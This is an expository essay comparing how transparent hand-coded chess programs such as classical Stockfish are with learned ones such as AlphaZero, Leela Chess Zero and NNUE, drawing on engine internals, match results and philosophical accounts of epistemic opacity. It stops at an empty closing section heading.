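# Comparing the transparency of hand-coded and learned game-playing systems of superhuman strength

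## What kinds of system are being compared, and what does transparency mean?

IBM's Deep Blue defeated the human world champion at chess in 1997, and chess programs have grown stronger since. For two decades, people wrote the best of them rule by rule. A rook on an open file, for example, earned a bonus because a programmer had put that bonus into the code. Later programs learned the game by training, and their knowledge of chess is stored in millions of numerical weights that nobody chose individually. Programs of both kinds can beat every human player.

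Transparency, which much of the literature calls interpretability, is the degree to which a given reader can know how and why a system reaches its decisions. Whether a hand-coded program is more transparent than a learned one depends on what the reader has to know. Most people would pick the hand-coded program, since anyone who knows the programming language can read its rules, while nobody can read ten million learned weights. But even someone who has read every rule cannot say what move the program will play, because it applies those rules to many millions of positions before it moves.

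Chess suits this comparison better than Go. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, no scientist found successful heuristics for Go, so learned Go programs have no hand-coded counterpart of similar strength.

### How a chess program chooses a move

A chess program has two main parts. Search tries out sequences of future moves, and the evaluation function scores the position at the end of each sequence without looking further ahead. The program needs these scores because it cannot follow every game to its end. White has 20 possible moves at the start and usually many more later. According to the FAQ of Stockfish, the leading open-source chess program, a program that tried every possible move would search perhaps eight or ten half-moves ahead.

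Scores are traditionally given in pawns, so +1.0 means that White is better by about one pawn. Suppose White can play A or B, and Black has two replies to each. The evaluation function scores the two positions after A at +3.0 and −1.0, and the two positions after B at +0.5 and +0.2. Black will choose the reply that is worse for White, so A is worth −1.0 and B is worth +0.2. White therefore plays B, even though A could lead to the highest-scoring position. This way of passing scores back up the tree is called minimax.

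A program can often reach the same answer with less work. If it has already examined B and then finds the −1.0 reply to A, it can skip Black's other reply, since A can no longer beat +0.2. Alpha-beta pruning makes such cuts, which never change the result. Stockfish also makes riskier cuts, using rules of thumb to drop or shorten lines that look poor, and it lengthens lines that look important, such as checks. Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2022), in *Chess AI*, gave Stockfish 14 a famous endgame puzzle with a forced checkmate 29 half-moves deep. The program found the checkmate only at a nominal depth of about 40, probably because its sorting rules had put a key sacrifice near the bottom of its list of moves.

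### A written evaluation function and a trained one

The crudest evaluation function counts material: nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight, one for a pawn. Cafiero (2026), in *Chess*, a set of university course notes, quotes Claude Shannon's remark of 1950 that chess has no known simple and exact evaluating function. Programmers have therefore piled up approximations. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, give the general form that Stockfish used at the time:

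$$v(s,w) = \phi(s)^{\top} w$$

Here $\phi(s)$ is a list of hand-made features of the position $s$, and $w$ is a list of weights. The program multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results.

The source code of Stockfish 12, available in Debian's public archive, gives a full-scale example. Its classical evaluation can print a table of thirteen named terms, including material, mobility, threats, passed pawns and king safety. Most bonuses have two values, one for the middlegame and one for the endgame, and the program blends the two totals according to the phase of the game. In its internal units, a rook on an open file adds 48 in the middlegame and 27 in the endgame. A knight with no useful square to go to subtracts 62 in the middlegame and 81 in the endgame.

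Because of how it handles king safety, the real function is not quite the plain weighted sum of the formula. The code builds up a danger count, adding 185 for each weak square around the king and subtracting 873 if the opponent has no queen. It then squares the count and divides by 4,096 to get the middlegame penalty, so a count of 1,000 gives a penalty of 244 units and a count of 2,000 gives 976. Comments in the code still explain what each ingredient counts. Silver and colleagues note that the weights came from a mixture of manual and automatic tuning.

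A neural network does the same job with arithmetic whose terms aren't labelled with chess concepts. Its units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training starts from arbitrary weights and adjusts them in small steps, over very many examples, until the output is close to a target.

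NNUE, the small network that Stockfish adopted in 2020, takes this form. *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine*, a post on the mathematics blog cp4space, describes it layer by layer. The inputs are two lists of 41,024 yes-or-no entries, one from each king's point of view. A typical entry records whether an enemy knight stands on f4 while one's own king stands on g1. The first layer turns each list into 256 numbers. Two layers of 32 units follow, and then a single output, the score. The first layer has about 10.5 million weights and the rest have about 17,500. A reader can say exactly what every input means, but the 256 numbers that the first layer computes from each list have no labels.

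The network was at first trained on scores that Stockfish computed for millions of positions, using a deep search with the hand-written classical evaluation. Stockfish 12 contained both evaluations. The developers removed the classical one in Stockfish 16.1, and the network in Stockfish 19, released in 2026, was trained on hundreds of billions of positions scored by another learned program, Leela Chess Zero. Stockfish is therefore hand-coded up to version 11 and has a fully learned evaluation from version 16.1 on. It has kept its alpha-beta search, with all the hand-written rules of thumb.

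AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind introduced in 2017, departs further from the written tradition. Its network returns two things for a position $s$: a probability for each possible move, $\mathbf{p}$, and an expected result, $v$, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. Maharaj and colleagues describe the body of the network as 19 blocks of layers that feed two separate outputs. AlphaZero began with random weights, knew only the rules, and played 44 million games of chess against itself. After each game, training adjusted the weights $\theta$ to reduce

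$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the error in predicting the actual result $z$. The second term grows as the network's move probabilities diverge from $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the move preferences produced by the search. The last term keeps the weights small.

AlphaZero's search differs from Stockfish's as well. Monte Carlo tree search runs many simulations, each of which walks down the tree from the current position. At every step it picks the move $a$ with the highest value of

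$$q_a + k\,p_a\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n_a}$$

$q_a$ is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, $p_a$ is the network's probability for it, $n_a$ counts the visits to it, $n$ is the total number of visits to all the moves available at that point, and $k$ sets how much to explore. The search first favors moves to which the network gives a high probability, then relies increasingly on the simulation results. When the search ends, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits.

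In the example above, suppose that ten simulations go through A and nine of them follow Black's stronger reply. If we keep the pawn scores for comparison, the average for A is −0.6, compared with −1.0 under minimax, and more visits to the stronger reply would lower it further. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits a network because the network's errors tend to cancel out over a large subtree, while minimax carries the biggest error to the top of the subtree. Based on the figures in DeepMind's *AlphaZero* announcement, AlphaZero examined about a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish.

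Some programs are partly hand-coded and partly learned. Meep, an earlier chess program that Silver and colleagues mention, scored positions with a weighted sum of handcrafted features but learned all the weights through self-play, starting from random values. Because people chose the features, a reader can understand what they mean about as easily as in the classical Stockfish.

### Elo ratings and superhuman strength

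Chess players and programs measure strength by Elo rating, a number calculated from results. A difference in rating predicts a score. If A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, then A's expected share of the points is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91 percent. The formula can also convert a score into a rating gap. In one test from Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the version with the network played 60,000 games against the version with the classical evaluation. It won 24,193, drew 27,264 and lost 8,543, a score of 63 percent, which corresponds to a gap of about 93 Elo.

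A rating is meaningful only within the pool of opponents and the playing conditions that produced it. At the top level, frequent draws also keep rating differences small. The Stockfish FAQ gives the example of 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, a convincing victory that is worth only about 60 rating points. It also says that rating Stockfish on the human scale is almost impossible, because a human would first have to draw and win a few games against it.

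"Superhuman" means stronger than the best human, and Stockfish 18 meets that standard even on old or low-end hardware. Two superhuman programs can still differ by hundreds of rating points, and the weaker one may be easier to follow simply because it does less. The interesting comparison is therefore between a hand-coded and a learned system of equal strength.

### Three senses of transparency

The usual vocabulary for such comparisons comes from machine learning. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and distinguished three possible meanings of transparency: simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency. Lipton wrote mainly about supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and left reinforcement learning aside. Mohan, Zhang and Lindauer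 (2023) use the same definitions for reinforcement learning in *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, so there is precedent for applying them to AlphaZero.

A model is simulatable if a person could take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation to the output. Lipton argues that unwieldy rule lists and deep decision trees can be less transparent by this standard than a fairly compact neural network. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions. With thirty questions on each path, it can have a billion endings, too many for anyone to survey, whereas a network with a few dozen weights fits on a sheet of paper. However, a person can trace any one decision of that tree in thirty steps. Lipton acknowledges this difference and suggests that there may be two types of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on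 the computation needed for a single output.

In chess, a patient reader could compute the evaluation function by hand, but could not follow the whole program. The classical evaluation of one position is manageable, and the 2020 network would take something like 33,000 additions and multiplications, or about ninety hours at ten seconds each. With either evaluation, the search covers too many positions to follow by hand. The Stockfish FAQ reports that version 15.1 examines about 1.5 moves per half-move at a depth of 50, which implies some 640 million positions. At one position per second, following the search for one move would take about twenty years.

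A system is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that can be stated on its own. The classical evaluation mostly meets this standard, since a programmer named its terms and a chess player recognises them. The network's inputs also have such meanings, but its later parameters and calculations mostly do not. Lipton warns, however, against taking named weights at face value. In a linear model, the link between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age. By the same reasoning, a bonus of 48 for a rook on an open file is the number that worked in combination with all the other terms, not the worth of an open file in general.

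For Lipton, algorithmic transparency concerns the training algorithm. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will converge on a unique solution, but they have no such guarantee for deep networks. Later writers have changed the meaning. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) uses the term to mean the ability to understand the procedure a model goes through to produce its output, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses it in much the same way.

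A chess program's procedure for choosing a move includes search, and including search in the comparison favors the learned system. Plain alpha-beta search is simple and has a proof of correctness, but Stockfish adds many special rules about when to cut, shorten or extend a line. AlphaZero uses none of these rules, and a single formula guides its simulations. If the network counts as one step in the procedure, AlphaZero's search is arguably easier to understand than Stockfish's.

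The widely used taxonomy in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) seems too simple in treating the three senses of transparency as levels, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. A network of ten weights is simulatable, because anyone can work through it with a pencil, but it isn't decomposable if no single weight means anything. If a model can be transparent in one sense but not another, a hand-coded system may be more transparent in one sense and a learned system in another.

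### Explanations given afterwards

Lipton separates all three senses from post-hoc explanation, which gives useful information about a decision after it is made but need not show how the system reached it. People explain their own decisions this way. A grandmaster can give reasons for a sacrifice, but the process that produced the reasons may be quite different from the one that produced the move. Lipton also describes a system in which one model chooses actions and another learns from human players' explanations to put a strategy into words. These explanations may be plausible but misdescribe what the first model does.

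Chess websites that label a move a blunder or a brilliancy also explain after the fact. Stockfish returns only scores and a best move, as its FAQ states, and the websites add the labels based on that output. A site could attach the same labels to scores from a hand-written or a trained evaluation function, so the labels don't help determine which is more transparent. The table of thirteen terms in Stockfish 12 differs because the code that prints those terms also computes the classical score.

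## Have a hand-coded and a learned system ever been equally strong?

Yes, a hand-coded and a learned chess program were equally strong for about a year and a half. Between February 2019 and August 2020, the hand-coded Stockfish and the learned Leela Chess Zero met in four championship finals and won two each. AlphaZero had already beaten Stockfish by then, and hand-written evaluation functions have since fallen far behind neural networks.

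### AlphaZero's two matches

When Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, no learned system could match it. Researchers had trained neural networks to play chess, but those networks still relied on human concepts. For example, NeuroChess, a 1995 program, took the number of weak pawns on the board as one of its inputs, according to Maharaj and colleagues.

The first serious rival was AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues introduced in a December 2017 preprint. They reported that in a 100-game match against Stockfish 8, at one minute per move, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, which implies a gap of about 100 Elo.

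Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, objected to the match conditions. He said, in comments published in Doggers's *AlphaZero Chess*, that this Stockfish was a year old and ran on more search threads than anyone had properly tested. He also said that its hash table, which stores positions already examined, was far too small, and that the fixed minute per move made its rules for spending extra time at critical moments useless. He expected many more draws under normal conditions. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura objected to the hardware, comparing AlphaZero's to a supercomputer and Stockfish's to a laptop.

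A year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported a new match of 1,000 games in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as it did in the computer championship, and its hash table was now 32 gigabytes, according to ChessBase. AlphaZero won 155 games, drew 839 and lost 6, a score of 57 percent and a gap of about 52 Elo. Romstad had been right about the draws, which rose from 72 to 84 percent, and the gap had roughly halved. AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a book of prepared openings.

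AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. It also won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, examining about one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish examined.

AlphaZero and Stockfish were equally strong at one point in AlphaZero's training, though not in either of their matches. Silver and colleagues tracked AlphaZero's rating at one second per move, and it passed Stockfish's after four hours, at 300,000 of 700,000 training steps. A copy of the network saved at about that point would have matched Stockfish at that speed. DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so outsiders cannot examine such a copy.

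### Four finals against Leela

Anyone can inspect Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that volunteers built using AlphaZero's design. In February 2019 it played Stockfish in the final of season 14 of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a leading contest for chess programs. *TCEC14* (Haworth and Hernandez, 2019) gives the official account. Each program had two hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. Stockfish ran on a 44-core server, while Leela ran on a small computer with two graphics cards. The organizers chose the openings, aiming for a winner in at least a fifth of the games.

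Stockfish beat Leela 50.5 to 49.5, with 10 wins, 81 draws and 9 losses. That implies a gap of about 3 Elo, with a margin of error of about 30 either way. In game 65, Leela reached a winning endgame but only drew. Under the previous season's rules, the organizers would have stopped the game and awarded it to Leela. If every other result had stayed the same, the match would then have ended 50–50.

Stockfish still had its hand-written evaluation when season 19 began in August 2020. According to *The 19th Top Chess Engine Championship, TCEC19*, a key question then was whether a new Stockfish with a neural network would appear.

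The table lists the main matches between the hand-coded Stockfish and the two learned programs, with the rating gap that each score implies.

| Match | Stockfish | Learned program | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, 2017 | 36 | 64 | 100 for AlphaZero |
| AlphaZero, 2018 | 425.5 | 574.5 | 52 for AlphaZero |
| Leela, TCEC 14 final, 2019 | 50.5 | 49.5 | 3 for Stockfish |
| Leela, TCEC 14 bonus match, 2019 | 44 | 56 | 42 for Leela |
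| Leela, TCEC 15 final, 2019 | 46.5 | 53.5 | 24 for Leela |
| Leela, TCEC 17 final, 2020 | 47.5 | 52.5 | 17 for Leela |
| Leela, TCEC 18 final, 2020 | 53.5 | 46.5 | 24 for Stockfish |

Across the four finals, Leela scored 202 points and Stockfish scored 198. The totals are nearly equal, though both programs changed between seasons, so the finals weren't one long match between the same two versions.

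The exception is the bonus match, which the programs played faster, with 12 minutes per game plus 3 seconds per move, and from the normal starting position. Leela won 16 games and lost 4. Haworth and Hernandez suggest that Leela may have benefited from sticking to its preferred openings. Two programs that are equally strong when someone else picks the openings can therefore be about 40 rating points apart when they pick their own.

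### One search, two evaluations

Stockfish and Leela differ in search, evaluation and hardware, so if one is more transparent, it will be hard to say which difference explains it. A cleaner experiment would change only the evaluation function. This is possible with Stockfish 16, which contains both the classical evaluation and a neural network.

Pohl (2025), in *Comparison between SF 16 NNUE and SF 16 HCE*, compared Stockfish 16 using a neural network with Stockfish 16 using its handcrafted evaluation (HCE). The handcrafted version played 1,000 games against each of 14 other programs, at three minutes per game plus one second per move on a single processor thread, and earned a rating of 3484. The network version had a rating of 3779 on the same list. Each rating has a margin of error of only 3 or 4 points, so chance does not explain the 295-point gap. With a gap that size, the network version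 should score about 85 percent against the handcrafted one.

Jörg Oster, another member of the forum where Pohl posted the result, disputed the conclusion that the network alone was worth nearly 300 points. By version 16, developers had spent years improving the search for use with the network, and Oster doubted that those improvements also helped the classical evaluation. His doubt is reasonable because many search rules depend on the evaluation's scores. For example, futility pruning drops a line when its score is below a threshold and unlikely to rise enough to matter. If programmers set that threshold to suit the network's scores, it may drop the wrong lines with the classical evaluation.

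Another forum member pointed to an entry on Pohl's list called "Stockfish final HCE", with a rating of 3470. Judging by the name, this is the last version from before the network was added, with a search tuned for the hand-written evaluation. If so, about three years of work on the search gained the classical evaluation only 14 points, which supports Oster. But it also means that the classical evaluation does no better with its own search, and that hand-coded Stockfish at its best was still about 300 points below the network version of Stockfish 16. In the developers' 2020 test, when the network was new, the gap was only about 93 points. Better networks and a better-adapted search both widened it, but these figures don't show how much each contributed.

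The pair that differs only in evaluation is therefore far from equal, while the equal pair differs in almost everything.

Stockfish's developers will probably not produce a new hand-coded engine that can compete with learned ones. In their tests, Stockfish 16.1, the first version without the hand-coded "classical" evaluation, gained up to 27 Elo over its predecessor. Stockfish 18 gained up to 46, and Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, up to 44. Stockfish now learns from scores produced by its old rival, Leela.

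### Go, shogi and fog-of-war chess

No hand-coded Go program has reached superhuman strength, because nobody found rules that worked. AlphaGo learned at first from records of games, according to *Learning to Play*. AlphaGo Zero, which AlphaZero played against in Go, learned from self-play.

Shogi, or Japanese chess, comes closer. Its best programs used alpha-beta search with many hand-written refinements, and by 2017 they had begun to beat human champions. But in the match that Silver and colleagues published, AlphaZero won 91.2 percent of its games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion, a gap of at least 400 Elo.

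The strongest program for fog-of-war chess is partly hand-coded and partly learned. In this variant, players see only the squares their own pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the king. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) presents the program, Obscuro, which was the first to play the variant at superhuman strength. Obscuro beat the top-ranked human by 16 games to 4.

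Zhang and Sandholm wrote Obscuro's search themselves. The program lists every position that fits what it has observed, usually up to a million, and builds a tree of possible continuations from a sample of at most a few hundred. It then computes an approximate equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player could gain much by changing only their own. It extends the tree along lines these strategies favor, while also exploring some other moves, and repeats the process until time runs out. Obscuro scores new positions with the neural network from Stockfish 14, which Stockfish's developers had trained for ordinary chess.

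Zhang and Sandholm also replaced the network with a simple hand-written evaluation that counts only material and the number of squares each player can see. The original scored 81.9 percent against this version over 1,000 games, a gap of about 260 Elo. The original also beat the top human 16–4, which implies a gap of about 240. Taken at face value, these results put the fully hand-coded version near the level of the best human. The comparison is crude because the human match had only 20 games and the programs played each other at a different speed. A richer hand-written evaluation might do better, but the published experiments did not include one.

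### Degrees of hand-coding

Stockfish 11 counts as hand-coded because people wrote its rules, although automatic tuning helped set the numbers in them. Since 2013, volunteers' computers have played tens of thousands of games to test a proposed change, and developers have kept the changes that passed. A programmer could explain the idea behind a bonus for some feature of a position, but developers kept the bonus because it won games. Training a network also keeps what works, but it adjusts millions of numbers at once, and nobody writes down a reason for any of them.

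The early network, in turn, owed much to the hand-written rules, since it learned from scores that the classical evaluation had helped to produce. Maharaj and colleagues compare the network to a multiplier of search depth, because it immediately estimates what an engine using the older function could find only by looking ahead.

People also still choose the network's inputs. Version 18 added inputs that record which pieces are under threat. In version 19, the developers removed the redundant ones and added inputs for pairs of pawns. Threats also had their own line in the classical evaluation's table of terms, but a programmer helped decide how much a threat was worth, which is now determined by training.

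Even AlphaZero is partly hand-coded, since people devised its search formula and board encoding. It therefore makes more sense to ask which parts of a program people wrote than to classify whole programs as hand-coded or learned. If an AI agent wrote a program's rules, the program would fit neither category.

### What a fair comparison has to fix

The first difficulty in comparing their strength is hardware. Stockfish cannot use graphics cards and Leela runs poorly without them, so TCEC's organizers give each kind of program its own computer and decide how powerful each should be. *The 17th Top Chess Engine Championship* (Haworth and Hernandez, 2020) reports that for season 17 the organizers raised the number of processor threads for the conventional programs from 43 to 176, about a fourfold increase, while the power of the graphics cards grew by a factor of 2.38. Leela still won the final,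 but a different upgrade could have changed their relative strength.

Maharaj and colleagues tried to define a fair comparison between Stockfish and Leela numerically. They used the ratio from a 2021 TCEC final, in which Stockfish examined about a thousand positions for every one that Leela examined. But that ratio depends on the machines the organizers chose, so it is only as fair as their choice. Romstad's description of the first AlphaZero match as "a comparison of apples to orangutans" still applies.

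Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did, so two such programs might be level at one second per move but not at one minute. A claim of equal strength therefore has to include the time limit and, as the TCEC bonus match suggests, should include the openings too.

The comparison must also settle what exactly is supposed to be transparent: the evaluation function, the whole program or a single decision.

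The hand-coded and network versions of Stockfish 16 are the best pair for comparing evaluation functions. They share a search, so any difference in transparency must come from the evaluation. The network version is stronger, but an experimenter could reduce its thinking time until the two scored evenly, without changing either evaluation function.

The best pair of whole programs to compare is Stockfish and Leela as they played in 2019. Comparing whole programs also means accounting for their search, including the number of positions it covers. At the speeds in the published AlphaZero match, Stockfish searches 3.6 billion positions in one minute and AlphaZero searches 3.6 million.

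Equal ratings are not enough for comparing single decisions, because programs that are evenly matched over 100 games can differ greatly in one position. In game 65 of the 2019 final, Stockfish's search had found Leela's winning line, but Leela's own search had not. In game 63, Leela began giving up pawns for a better position about eleven moves into play, and Stockfish's scores showed no serious problem until six moves later. Leela won in 41 moves. A fair test of single decisions should therefore use positions in which both programs choose the same move, or moves of about equal value. Otherwise one decision may be harder to explain only because it was a mistake.

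## Do philosophical accounts of opacity separate the two systems?

Some accounts separate the two systems, but the best-known definition of opacity does not. It comes from the study of computer simulations, which people write line by line and still cannot follow, and it counts both hand-coded and learned chess programs as opaque. Later accounts find a difference, mainly in the evaluation function. People know which features of a position a hand-written function uses, but nobody fully knows this for a trained network.

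### Humphreys's definition

Humphreys (2008) argued in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* that computing was pushing people out of the center of science. A physicist may understand every equation in a simulation, but no team of physicists can check all the calculations that lead from the equations to the result. Humphreys called such a process epistemically opaque. He defined a process as opaque to a person X at time t if and only if X does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at t. It is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of those elements.

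A lot depends on which elements of a process are relevant, and for Humphreys this varies with the kind of process. One reader of a mathematical proof may need a certain step to accept the theorem, while another finds the step too trivial to be relevant.

Suppose that every position in a chess program's search is relevant. Nobody could go through all the positions that Stockfish examines in a minute, so its search is essentially opaque to any human. AlphaZero examines far fewer positions, but scoring just one takes at least one multiplication for each of its network's millions of weights. A million multiplications at ten seconds each would take a person nearly four months, so AlphaZero's search is essentially opaque as well.

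Even the positions needed to prove that the chosen move was best are too many for a reader to check. Grünke explains in *Computer-Based Methods of Knowledge Generation in Science* that the number of positions grows about fortyfold with each further half-move, and that alpha-beta pruning at best reduces the total to roughly its square root. For a search of ten half-moves, the square root of $40^{10}$ is $40^5$, or about 100 million positions. A reader checking AlphaZero's choice can't take even this shortcut, because the choice depends on visit counts from the whole search.

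A yes-or-no definition cannot rank two systems that are both opaque. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds Humphreys's definition too narrow and treats opacity as how difficult it is for people to know and understand why a process has the outcomes it has. On this account, one program can be more opaque than another. But if we measure the difficulty by counting the steps that nobody can follow, the result depends on what counts as a step. Stockfish examines more positions, but AlphaZero does far more arithmetic on each.

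### Grünke's argument about Stockfish and AlphaZero

*Chess, Artificial Intelligence, and Epistemic Opacity* (Grünke 2019) compares these two programs directly and argues that AlphaZero's success came with greater opacity. The paper later became a chapter of the dissertation just mentioned.

Grünke accepts that both programs are opaque in the same way insofar as they make too many calculations to follow, but distinguishes them by their evaluation functions. People deliberately put king safety and pawn structure into Stockfish's evaluation, and anyone can ask them why. AlphaZero's network developed its own features during training. These may resemble king safety and pawn structure, or a chess player may not recognize them at all.

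Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan studied AlphaZero's games in a book. They found familiar strategies in some games, and positions in others where AlphaZero followed none of the classical plans. Grünke doubts that studying the games can show what the network represents, because a chess position has endlessly many possible descriptions and a game almost never isolates one feature from the rest. Several descriptions may fit everything AlphaZero has played, and the right one may not have occurred to anybody. Grünke calls this uncertainty about what the network represents model-opacity, and holds that Stockfish has none.

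Grünke illustrates the practical difference with the 1997 match between Deep Blue and Garry Kasparov. In the first game, Deep Blue made an unexpected move because of a bug, which its programmers later found and fixed. If AlphaZero made such a move, its programmers would not know which weights to change.

People chose Stockfish's features on purpose, but they chose the numbers attached to those features less deliberately, since developers kept whatever values won games.

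The claim about repairs also needs narrowing. Grünke writes that nobody can predict what changing a single weight in the network would do. Stockfish's developers can't predict how a change to their code will affect its strength either, which is why they test it. But they can predict which way a score will move. If they make weak squares around a king count for more, the program will give a lower score to the side whose king is exposed. Nobody can make a comparable prediction about a typical weight in AlphaZero.

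The argument from games is weaker than it looks, because it depends on what DeepMind chose to release. If Stockfish's code were secret, people who studied its games would be just as unsure what its evaluation contained. Leela's weights are public, so people can study its network as well as its games.

Finally, the extra opacity has little to do with the extra strength. In 2019 Leela had the same model-opacity as AlphaZero but was only about level with Stockfish. A copy of AlphaZero's network saved after an hour of training would play worse than Stockfish and be no easier to read than the fully trained network. Nor does all learning produce model-opacity. By Grünke's reasoning, it depends on whether people or training created the features. Meep, the older program, learned its weights through self-play but used features that people had chosen, so it has no model-opacity.

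### Three levels of opacity

In another chapter of the dissertation, the philosopher Florian Boge and Grünke add a third level to Humphreys's two. Let $R(i,X,t)$ mean that a piece of information $i$ about a process is relevant to an agent $X$ at time $t$, and $K(X,i,t)$ that $X$ knows it then. Leaving out a term for the agent's nature, the three definitions are:

$$\text{opaque to } X \text{ at } t:\quad \exists i\,[R(i,X,t) \wedge \neg K(X,i,t)]$$

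$$\text{essentially opaque to } X:\quad \forall t\,\exists i\,[R(i,X,t) \wedge \neg K(X,i,t)]$$

$$\text{fundamentally opaque}:\quad \forall X\,\forall t\,\exists i\,[R(i,X,t) \wedge \neg K(X,i,t)]$$

The first line means that X is missing something relevant at this moment. The second means that X is missing something at every moment, though not necessarily the same thing each time. For instance, a reader can look up any position that Stockfish searched, but will never know all of them at once. The third means that every possible agent is always missing something, however intelligent it is.

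Boge and Grünke distinguish the second level from the third using Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that can calculate without limit. The demon could work through the whole of Stockfish's or AlphaZero's search. It could also replay AlphaZero's training if it knew the starting weights and the random choices made during training. These kinds of opacity are therefore contingent, meaning they depend on the observer's limits.

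Boge and Grünke consider training distinctive because nobody directs its individual steps, whereas the person writing a simulation intervenes repeatedly. Hand-coded Stockfish falls somewhere between the two because of its automatic tuning.

Grünke's chess paper suggests that the demon would not know what AlphaZero's network represents, since no algorithm can list every possible description of a chess position. Model-opacity would then be fundamental. In their joint chapter, which discusses a similar problem in particle physics, Boge and Grünke more cautiously call this a speculation.

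The caution is justified because chess has a finite number of positions, so the demon could run the network on all of them and check any proposed description against the results. It might find two descriptions that fit equally well and have no way to choose between them, but it would still know far more than anyone knows now. Scientists have also found good hypotheses about nature without an algorithm that lists every possible one.

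### How a model works and what it has learned

In later work, Boge distinguished two kinds of opacity, either of which can occur without the other. Greif summarizes them in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*. H-opacity (for "how") means that an observer has no insight into how a model operates, and w-opacity (for "what") means that the observer has no insight into what it represents.

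Boge writes in *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge* that all three levels of opacity can occur without AI. Even the manufacturers of measuring instruments don't fully know how their products behave in detail. With neural networks, people also don't know what the machine has found in the data.

Boge's example is an experiment by the physicists Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek, who trained a network to recognize particle collisions that involved a new particle. They then removed information about one quantity, a mass, from the data. In the simplest case the network could then only guess, so it must have been relying on the mass. In a second case, according to Boge and Grünke, the network still did better than chance until the physicists also removed information about the angles at which particles flew off. The method worked well because the physicists already knew from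 theory which quantities to try. Chess players also have concepts to try, such as king safety, but no theory that guarantees these are the right ones.

Boge's distinction clearly separates the two systems if we consider only their evaluation functions. Given enough time, a reader could follow the arithmetic behind a single score in either system, but only AlphaZero's network is w-opaque.

For whole programs the difference is smaller, because search can produce plans that nobody wrote down. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg's point that a computer tracking every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape, and nobody would know how to find turbulence in it. Similarly, a record of Stockfish's search contains everything that led the program to give up a pawn, but no entry is labelled "attack on the king".

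### Creel's three kinds of transparency

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel divides transparency into three kinds, based on what a person knows about a program. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn an input into an output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of one particular run, including the hardware and the data. According to Creel, a system can have any one of them without the others.

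Hand-written programs can lack functional transparency because of kludges, which are patches that programmers add because they work rather than on principle. Creel's example is climate models, in which patches accumulate until they obscure the algorithm. Stockfish's search has grown in a similar way, as developers added special rules to a simple method. Most of these rules have an idea behind them, so they aren't pure kludges, but their exact thresholds often come close.

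Creel points out that a learned system has two algorithms, one that guides training and one that training produces. Anyone can know AlphaZero's training algorithm, but nobody can state the rules by which the trained network turns a position into a score. Stockfish's evaluation function is therefore more functionally transparent than AlphaZero's, though AlphaZero's search, which uses a single formula, is clearer than Stockfish's.

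Structural transparency requires understanding how the parts of a program work together, as well as being able to read the code. People often lack this understanding even of programs they wrote themselves. Creel describes two standard cosmology software packages that scientists used to compute the same function. When they compared the results, they discovered coding errors in software that the field had been relying on. Stockfish's code has named functions and helpful comments, but its parts interact in ways that are hard to foresee. The forum dispute about Stockfish 16 concerned one such interaction, between the search rules and the evaluation function, and nobody settled it by reading the code.

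AlphaZero's network is easy to diagram because it repeats the same kind of block. Creel argues that such a diagram is of little use when the parts are tiny, simple and very numerous, since it doesn't show how much each part contributed to a result. Stockfish's structure is therefore more transparent, though by less than you might expect from its readable code.

The two systems are closer in run transparency. Both can record the positions they examine and the scores they give them, though AlphaZero's record would be much shorter. Hardware also matters, because when Stockfish runs on several processor threads, small timing differences can change which positions it searches, so the same program may not search the same tree twice. Tord Romstad's complaints about Stockfish's settings in the first AlphaZero match concerned the run rather than the code.

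Creel also warns against judging a whole system by a single run that is easy to trace, such as one that stops immediately with an error message. The equivalent in chess is a position with only one legal move, where any program's choice is easy to explain.

Creel's scheme does not establish which system is more transparent overall. Stockfish's evaluation is more transparent in its algorithm and structure, AlphaZero's search is more transparent in its algorithm, and records of their runs do not make either system much more transparent than the other. The scheme does not specify how to weigh these differences.

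### Greif's defense of opacity

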